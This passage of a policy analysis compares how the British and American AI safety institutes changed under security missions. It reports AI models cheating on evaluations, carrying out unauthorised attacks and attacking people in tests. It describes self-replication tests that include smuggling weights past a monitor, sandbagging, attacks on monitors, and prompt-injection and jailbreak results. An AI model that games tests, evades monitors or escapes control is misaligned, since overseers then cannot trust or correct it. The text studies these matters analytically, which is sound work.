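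The same argument implies that misalignment, which is rather abstract for most people, should be easy to securitize. Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite, because they think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will dismiss the danger as science fiction. They add that this may also make a preventive war less likely. Perhaps an abstract danger persuades people only when it involves a familiar enemy, such as China, and misalignment has none.

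### Problems with the theory

The theory is hard to prove wrong, which is a serious weakness. A theorist can explain government action on misalignment as a win for the humanity version and inaction as a win for the national version. Sears's three conditions help, because researchers can assess them before they know the outcome. A binding agreement between Washington and Beijing on loss of control, reached while their rivalry was still intense, would count against the theory. Scholars also sometimes disagree about past cases. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas others would call the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 at least a partial success. Almost a decade after the 1998 book, Stritzel (2007) wrote that scholars had only just begun to turn the idea into a more comprehensive theory.

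The theory also centres on what people say, but much of security-led oversight happens out of public view. For example, the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so the public can't accept or reject it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) argues that securitization explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how different governments respond to the threat in practice.

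Researchers measured which words appeared unusually often near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The strongest association was with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. None of the top five words in any of the three places refers directly to losing control of a system. This is weak evidence about security-led oversight, since the American texts include President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, and word patterns don't show what officials do. But it suggests that a government's existing institutions matter as much as the threat its leaders describe.

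Hobson and Corry argue that treating AI as a threat to all humanity is also a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry warn that such thinking can lead to worldwide surveillance, so an emergency effort against misalignment could damage civil liberties. Fear of catastrophe also does not always produce restraint. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, found that apocalyptic visions increasingly steer governments towards managing risks and limiting the spread of weapons, at the expense of disarmament or bans.

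Nuclear arms control is the best counterexample to the idea that thinking in terms of national security leads to racing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even". The next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. Both governments did this largely because they thought it made their own countries safer. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) likewise describes national security and the survival of humanity as often intertwined. Security concerns might also motivate cooperation on misalignment, since a Chinese system that nobody could control would endanger Americans too.

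But those agreements followed a frightening near miss, and each side could count the other's missiles from space. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They think joint safety research might succeed where other agreements fail, because it would need much less inspection than a treaty limiting development and would make whoever first builds superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of a technology race in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

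## What did Britain's institute drop and keep in becoming the AI Security Institute?

Britain offers the best test so far of whether a security mission displaces work on other AI risks, because the same institute has published research under both missions. It was the AI Safety Institute for 15 months and has been the AI Security Institute for almost 22.

### The remit of 2023

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the science and technology ministry (DSIT), ministers said they wanted the new body to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models and share its findings, but it wasn't a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

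The institute's early tests would probably cover four areas. The institute would measure dual-use capabilities, meaning how much a model could help someone with cybercrime, disinformation, or biological and chemical weapons. It would attack developers' safeguards to see whether they held. It would assess the risk of losing control of a model by looking for abilities such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself. It would also test for societal impacts, covering psychological effects, manipulation, damage to democracy, privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

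Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, advertised this breadth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The founding paper also put "both AI safety and security" in scope and argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, since the tests required very sensitive knowledge. Security was therefore part of the plan from the start, but Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, exaggerated when he later insisted that it had always been the focus.

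### What ministers changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would concentrate on. A new criminal misuse team would study, among other things, how to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

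Kyle said on the day of the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", although the same press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) went further in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, saying the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In a fuller letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, he clarified two points that the announcement had left open.

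One question, raised by Meyer, was who would deal with bias. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that his department was handling it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely.

The other was loss of control. The press release didn't mention it, which is probably why Meyer thought the institute had dropped it. Kyle now cited a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and added that "we cannot afford to ignore them". This passage came at the end of a letter mostly about criminals and hostile states, so a reader in February 2025 could reasonably have thought Kyle included it only as a courtesy.

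### Counting what the institute published

AISI's research since then is better evidence than either document. AISI's blog page, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from February 2024 to the renaming and 72 from March 2025 to the end of October 2026. The table groups them based on their titles and summaries, and leaves out those about partnerships, software tools and general testing methods.

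| Main subject of post | Before the renaming (12 months) | After the renaming (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber | 1 | 8 |
| Other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
| Loss of control, including ways to monitor and contain models | 2 | 9 |
| Alignment and models' conduct | 0 | 8 |
| Societal impacts | 2 | 8 |

This measure is crude because someone else would classify a few posts differently, and a post may represent a week's work or a year's. Some posts from before the renaming covered several subjects, including one from May 2024 on cyber, chemical, biological and agent tests. The institute was also growing fast, so posts on almost every subject would have increased even without the renaming. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute, and has more than 100 technical staff now.

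Still, misalignment got more attention than critics of a security mission would have predicted. Of the 44 posts after the renaming, 17 were about loss of control or alignment and eight were about cyber. All eight cyber posts date from 2026, at least ten months after the renaming, when models were getting much better at hacking. The institute seems to have responded more to what models could do than to the name ministers gave it.

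Its cyber findings were alarming enough to justify the attention. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish on their own was doubling every few months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. It also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

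AISI continued the safeguards work that the 2023 paper had promised. In February 2026 it published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and used the method against the best-defended systems.

Biology and chemistry are harder to judge. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists "dual-use science" among its priorities but deliberately gives no details. AISI has published only two biology posts since the renaming, both on the same day in October 2026. In one, it tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. This worked, but the protection might not survive further training. Secrecy probably explains the small number of posts better than a lack of effort does.

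### Can a model copy itself?

The best-documented study of loss of control since the renaming is RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI released in spring 2025. To spread across the internet without human help, a model would have to get money and computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. AISI divided these steps into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it.

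The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing more than 30 systems, found that average success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Five leading models tested in the third quarter of 2025 were good at getting computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The institute also warned that a model with a perfect score might still fail to replicate itself in the real world, or might never try to.

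RepliBench measures ability, and a security agency might well have built something like it, because a stolen or runaway model is a recognisable threat. Studying whether models would misbehave of their own accord takes AISI further from ordinary security work. Researchers there have looked at this in several ways since the renaming:

- In November 2025 they reported alignment tests on three Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.
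- In December 2025 they published an "auditing game", an exercise in which one team gives some models a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. The fault was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and the researchers compared ten ways of detecting it.
- In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in every one of AISI's cyber capability evaluations.
- In September 2026 they found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

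AISI's tests in which four models showed no sabotage and its simulations of Mythos 5's attack on an outsider belong to the same line of work. As of December 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of a model sandbagging or spontaneously trying to replicate itself. By the following autumn, it was investigating why a model had attacked real people during one of its own tests. Its staff already had the methods because they had spent a year and a half developing them under the security label.

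These studies also bear on distortion, the worry that officials will pursue misaligned models abroad and ignore those at home or among allies. AISI has publicly criticised the behaviour of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies that give it voluntary access. Britain had also signed an agreement with Anthropic on the day the institute was renamed. So far, AISI has assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 mainly for hacking ability. But avoiding distortion is easier for Britain than for the United States, because Britain has less of a lead to protect.

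### The Alignment Project

Some of AISI's alignment research has no obvious connection with spies or criminals. Its alignment team studies how people could be sure that a system far more capable than they are is being honest with them. In one approach, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person with less expertise judges. This could help if lies are easier to spot once an opponent points them out.

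A dishonest debater might quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find the mistake. The team is looking for conditions under which that can't happen. It also wants proofs, which it calls asymptotic guarantees, that a system trained to completion must have some property, such as honesty. It would then need experiments to show that real training gets close enough to completion for the proofs to matter.

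AISI also pays other people to work on such questions through the Alignment Project, which it runs with outside partners. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That is a lot for this field, though it comes from several sources and AISI's own budget is £66 million a year. No post on the institute's blog from before the renaming describes a similar fund.

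Ministers' public justifications for this work have become steadily more direct, although a sceptic could say they tolerated it because it was cheap and researchers liked it. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grant scheme under the new name, which put "oversight and control" of powerful systems alongside preventing misuse and protecting critical industries. The government's later *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the Alignment Project as research into unintended autonomous behaviour and potential loss of control.

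In November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk of losing control of AI. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

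Burnham responded by making human control of AI the main theme of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter alone may not explain his urgency, since he also spoke in the same session about a cyber-attack on the pensions ministry. Even so, the institute would be unlikely to have written the letter if its security mission had pushed it away from misalignment.

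### Which societal harms survived?

AISI kept much more of its societal research than the announcement suggested, but gave different reasons for doing it. The 2025 agenda has a "human influence" team that studies whether AI can manipulate people or exploit their emotional attachment to a chatbot. In one experiment, a player chats with a second player and tries to work out their gender, while the second player may have instructions to lie. AI systems play both roles, so the researchers can measure how well they deceive people and detect deception. The agenda describes these skills as a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control, whereas the 2023 remit had put manipulation under societal impacts.

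Another team, on "societal resilience", began work in 2025 on risks such as overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that damage people's health, and disruption to jobs. Its work covers some consumer harms and some accidents. The institute has since published research on a surprisingly broad range of topics for a security body, including the political information chatbots give, their ability to persuade, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

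Bias and discrimination have disappeared from the institute's research agenda. The agenda also has no line of research on privacy, though ministers hadn't said they were dropping it. Privacy still comes up in places, such as an international exercise in July 2025 that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information.

The institute may not have lost much work on bias. It had promised to test models for bias, but its blog suggests it hadn't got far, since none of the 25 posts before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. In April 2025, after the renaming, it awarded 20 grants for research on AI's wider effects. Kyle's claim that its priorities were unchanged therefore fits its output better than its remit. The cancelled promise still matters for people who suffer discrimination, because the institute might have done the work once it had the staff.

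### An intelligence official in charge

In September 2025 the government appointed Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director of AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If leaders bring their old agencies' priorities with them, we would expect his appointment to turn AISI towards hackers and foreign states. The sandbagging study and another on how well monitoring systems catch sabotage by AI coding agents both came out that December, while he was director. He may have had little to do with either, since such research takes months and his deputies also mattered.

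Most of the people directing the institute's research had joined when it was still a safety institute. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, arrived from the AI industry in 2024. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist hired to lead the institute's societal work, became a research director and stayed. The institute's *About* page, from Beaumont's time, lists alignment, control and human influence among its research areas. Wilson's account of agencies would predict this continuity, since the researchers' daily tasks hardly changed.

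The continuity might not last. Jade Leung, who built up the institute's technical research as chief technology officer, stepped back from that job at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair. By late November de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute. In July the government had also moved AISI from the science ministry, which it was breaking up, to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. This gives AISI a shorter route to the prime minister, who now wants standards and advice from it quickly. Although AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, its hundred or so technical staff could still run out of time for slow research.

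### Critics and the government's reply

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring bias could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, feared that leaving aside questions about training data would let the largest internet companies decide them.

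The AI Now Institute is an American research group critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), worried more about how well Britain's institute would do security work than about what it would stop doing. AI companies were starting to sell their models to defence agencies, and she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could result in unsafe systems being declared safe. She wanted safety evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry.

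Her warning has proved only partly right. AISI's scrutiny doesn't look superficial. Transformer notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic list weaknesses that AISI found in their latest models, and in July 2026 AISI reported on attacks against the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI. But it still depends on companies' goodwill for access and works with them as a technical partner, which is awkward for an evaluator. The same was true of the safety institute in 2023, so the security mission didn't cause the problem.

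Hogarth answered the critics by describing a team of scientists "focused on evaluating serious risks to the public" and called the new partnerships the next stage of that work. Kyle said the change would protect citizens from people who might use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Neither answered Birtwistle directly. A biased recruitment tool can seriously harm the person who loses the job, even when nobody is attacking anyone. Kyle gave a better answer in his letter, where he said that other parts of his department would handle bias.

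### What happened to each topic

| Topic in the 2023 remit | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Kept, with little published detail |
| Cyber misuse | Kept, with much more published work from 2026 |
| Safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept and expanded |
| Alignment | Grew from a minor research topic into a large programme |
| Manipulation, emotional effects, harm to democracy | Kept under new names, partly as security risks |
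| Privacy | No research team of its own, and no announcement |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped by AISI, and assigned by Kyle to other programmes |

Bias is therefore the clearest candidate for neglect, and whether it has been neglected depends on the programmes Kyle named. As he described them, they support fairer products and safer adoption, and neither tests frontier models before release. The department that ran them has since been broken up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) reassigns its work on online safety and misinformation but doesn't mention AI bias. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke about protecting people from "new social harms". *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gives as examples a ban on AI-made intimate images and a social media ban for under-16s.

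Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can act against discriminatory uses of AI, but AISI is the body with access to unreleased models and the staff to test them. If a new model gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group than another, AISI could probably find out before the public did, but nobody has asked it to check.

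## What did the American institute drop and keep?

The American institute lost "safety" from its name less than four months after the British one did, but the reasons for its changes are harder to separate. British ministers gave AISI a new mission and kept funding its research. The Trump administration gave the American institute, which had very little money, a security mission while also fighting regulation, cutting the federal workforce and trying to beat China.

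### Before the security mission

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The safety institute's job was to write guidelines for safe AI and evaluate new models, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Meyer adds that the concerns that led to it were as broad as those behind its British counterpart and included bias against minorities.

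The institute was interested in misuse, including hacking and weapons, well before Trump returned to office, so his appointees aren't solely responsible for that focus. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter that the trade association sent to the institute's director in September 2024, comments on a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST also lists an early test that the institute ran with its British counterpart on a model before release.

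In early February 2025 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure. Two weeks later Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, mainly people still on probation, which usually lasts a year. The institute was so new that most of its employees were on probation, and Meyer thought the cuts might be fatal. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected on security grounds, warning that the country would lose its ability to notice when AI might create nuclear or biological dangers. A government that cared mainly about security would have had good reason to spare the institute, so the plan looks more like indiscriminate cost-cutting.

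The institute survived, but Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to its outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". If that report is right, the institute was already dropping fairness three months before the administration announced a security remit. The administration was acting against what it saw as left-wing AI policy rather than responding to security concerns.

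### "Demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he rejected one kind of security argument and adopted another, complaining that officials had censored and regulated "under the guise of national security" while promising to keep American AI secure by national security standards.

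The center's new duties were just as mixed. It would sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American and "adversary" AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. It would work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also be industry's main contact in government and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

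The word "demonstrable" could easily have let an official dismiss misalignment as speculative, because in June 2025 most evidence that a model might escape its developer's control came from contrived laboratory tests. Security agencies don't usually require that kind of proof, since they plan for attacks that nobody has seen. That standard is closer to what companies ask for when they want regulators to show harm before acting. The word probably reflects the administration's dislike of regulation more than its interest in security.

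The standard also allowed the institute to take up misalignment again if the risk was demonstrated. AI agents demonstrated it in July 2026, when they broke into real organisations.

The list of duties also fits the distortion that securitization theory predicts. Officials would look for covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, though a model from any country could conceal its aims. The duties also include looking for vulnerabilities in American systems, but the statement doesn't specify what kind.

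In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan added to these tasks by asking the center to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The plan also covered AI failures. *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes a passage calling for "prudent planning" so that a failing system does little damage to critical services. This would include an accident at a power company, even if no one had attacked it.

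### Measuring Chinese models

The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. It had built the private ones with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar work.

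The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions among them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole users' login details. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

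CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This falls outside CAISI's concern with cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, but the Action Plan's tasks also included "malign foreign influence", and NIST presented censorship in the models' answers as a risk to consumers and developers as well as to national security.

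Misleading political answers are a domestic harm whoever built the chatbot, but in this case they were officially tested because they came from a rival power. The test included American models for comparison, but it looked only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it would have missed an American chatbot that misled people with homegrown political claims. Lutnick's declaration that "American AI dominates" left little doubt about what he wanted from the test.

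The next DeepSeek evaluation was drier. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, the center reported nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method that psychologists use to compare students who sit exams of varying difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

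pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The center then converted abilities into a points scale on which every 200 extra points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

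The center concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models that were only two months old. The difference came partly from benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including private ones. The center had committed to its tests before seeing the results. This public work is useful because a company picking a model has no other easy way to check a developer's claims.

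The staff seem to have reported what they found even when it didn't flatter American companies. V4 was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's message about cost. The center's next assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on that Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also never refused to help in ten tests of writing software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

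| What the center measured | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, including hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese party narratives | Yes | No | No |
| Misbehaviour with no attacker involved | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for misalignment. The center's hijacking test puts an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, hides an attacker's instructions among them, and checks whether the agent obeys. This is a good test of whether a criminal could turn someone's AI assistant against them, but an agent that deleted the emails on its own initiative would pass.

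### Agents and company agreements

AI agents became a large part of the center's other work. It invited comments on how to deploy them securely, and NIST set up an initiative to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another. The draft testing advice that accompanied NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also covers agents. This work mostly serves companies that want to sell or buy agents, though better tests would also help people who study misalignment.

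Testing American models depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar deals in 2024, which officials had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Axios called the announcement a sharp change from prioritizing fast innovation. Security fears seem to have widened the center's access, as defenders of a security mission would expect.

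The center's access didn't give it much influence. According to Transformer, it tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline in June, but the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers, and the test results apparently had little effect on it. The Commerce Department had also removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May, without explanation.

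### Two directors, a new name and a stop on reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Mitchell's sources gave a milder account, saying the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork.

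The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The White House was meanwhile becoming more involved in the center. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to have three senior staff from the center report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the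 center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please technology companies. Others thought the center might gain prominence, and perhaps money.

The center also got its current name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, already uses the phrase, and Reuters was using the center's new name by 12 October. The government now uses the phrase for AI in general, far more loosely than researchers do. The renaming seems to have changed little besides vocabulary.

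The halt on publishing was a bigger change. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The Journal published its story a week after the executive order that gave the NSA its new role in classifying models.

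Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June asking them to let the center publish where possible. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help outside researchers and allow American businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. So the halt in publishing had critics who shared the administration's wish to beat China. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August about the missing reports.

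Some reports overstate the halt. ABC News said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but the GLM-5.2 assessment went online on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). Later entries in NIST's list of updates cover another Chinese model, joint work with Britain's AISI, and guidance on AI incidents. On 24 November the center asked for comments on a new draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces. The attacker-help tests described earlier measure "uplift".

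Officials most likely stopped standalone reports on leading American models while allowing assessments of Chinese ones. But the assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of America's most dangerous models. Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available points on a test of exploiting browser flaws, against 21% for GLM-5.2. The center's view of Mythos Preview was available only in the appendix to that report.

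### How small is it?

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as the center, but it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the center's total for 2026 to about $15 million. AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center. The total raised for Britain's Alignment Project is more than twice what the center has for the year.

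Some members of Congress want to change this. In June a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most the rules allowed, and that a broader draft had proposed $100 million.

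Lawmakers have also discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to the Energy, Defense or State Department. One reason is that Commerce's job of promoting business can conflict with testing companies' products. Lawmakers who give this reason think a security department might protect safety work from commercial pressure, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that a security focus would crowd it out.

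### Which cause did what?

A security mission, hostility to regulation and a tiny budget should each lead a small institute to do less on misalignment and bias, so a shorter list of topics doesn't show which is the cause. A security mission should also bring secrecy and a focus on enemies. Hostility to regulation should bring friendlier terms for companies and demands for proof of harm. A tiny budget should make all the work thin, including work on hacking. The order of events can also help distinguish these explanations.

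| Change | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and safety wording disappears, March 2025 | Hostility to the previous government's AI policy | It came before the security remit |
| Planned layoffs, February 2025 | Cuts across the government | They threatened security work as well |
| Limit to "demonstrable" risks, June 2025 | Deregulation, with security choosing the examples | The same statement attacks regulation |
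| Assessments of Chinese models | Security and economic rivalry | The Action Plan asked for them |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | The quarrel with Anthropic | Transformer's account of the motive |
| Halt on model reports, June 2026 | Security | It followed the NSA's new role within days |
| No published tests of models' own conduct | Unclear, with money a strong candidate | AISI did such tests under a security mission |

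Britain is the best comparison for the last row. Its institute also has a security mission, but its alignment work grew, helped by far more money and a government that wasn't trying to get rid of AI rules. The security mission alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the American center neglected such work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Britain has less of a lead to protect.

Limited funding can't explain everything either. A center with $15 million could have run a few conduct tests, since it found the staff to estimate DeepSeek's prices and count its political narratives. A small budget limits how much an organisation does, but someone still sets the priorities, and the Action Plan had put Chinese models near the top.

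On this evidence, hostility to regulation was the main reason the center's remit narrowed in 2025, while security was the main reason the public could learn less in 2026. These judgements are shaky because the same officials favoured both deregulation and security. Lutnick, for example, saw no conflict between defending the country and freeing its companies from rules. Stanciuc treats the 2025 renaming as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, and few people at the time described it as a takeover by security officials.

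If Congress raised the center's budget without changing its mission, and staff then began testing how American models behave when nobody attacks them, lack of money would look like the main reason they hadn't done so before. If they instead only produced more assessments of Chinese models, the mission would be a better explanation.

### What survived on misalignment

The center kept at least one of the field's best-known specialists. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety when Transformer reported on it in the summer of 2026. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden.

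The clearest published sign that the American government still works on misalignment is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA. The NSA is a spy agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases in which the operator or an adversary directed the agent to act.

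This is real work on loss of control, and the NSA's involvement is some evidence that security agencies can see the problem. It also addresses the part of the problem closest to what they already do. The advice is voluntary, builds on established cyber-security practice, and aims to prevent incidents and respond to them quickly, so a developer could follow it carefully without learning why its model kept trying to escape.

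Accidents also got some attention. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the resulting report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Because of the halt on reports, it's impossible to tell how much more the institute has done. Christiano's colleagues may have tested American models for deception or sabotage and passed the results to the NSA or the White House, or they may have spent the summer measuring how well models can hack. Staff lists wouldn't show which, since one person can do both kinds of work.

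According to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit AISI with finding weaknesses don't credit the American center with finding any. The center may have found nothing new, it may have reported its findings privately, or the companies may not have had permission to mention its work.

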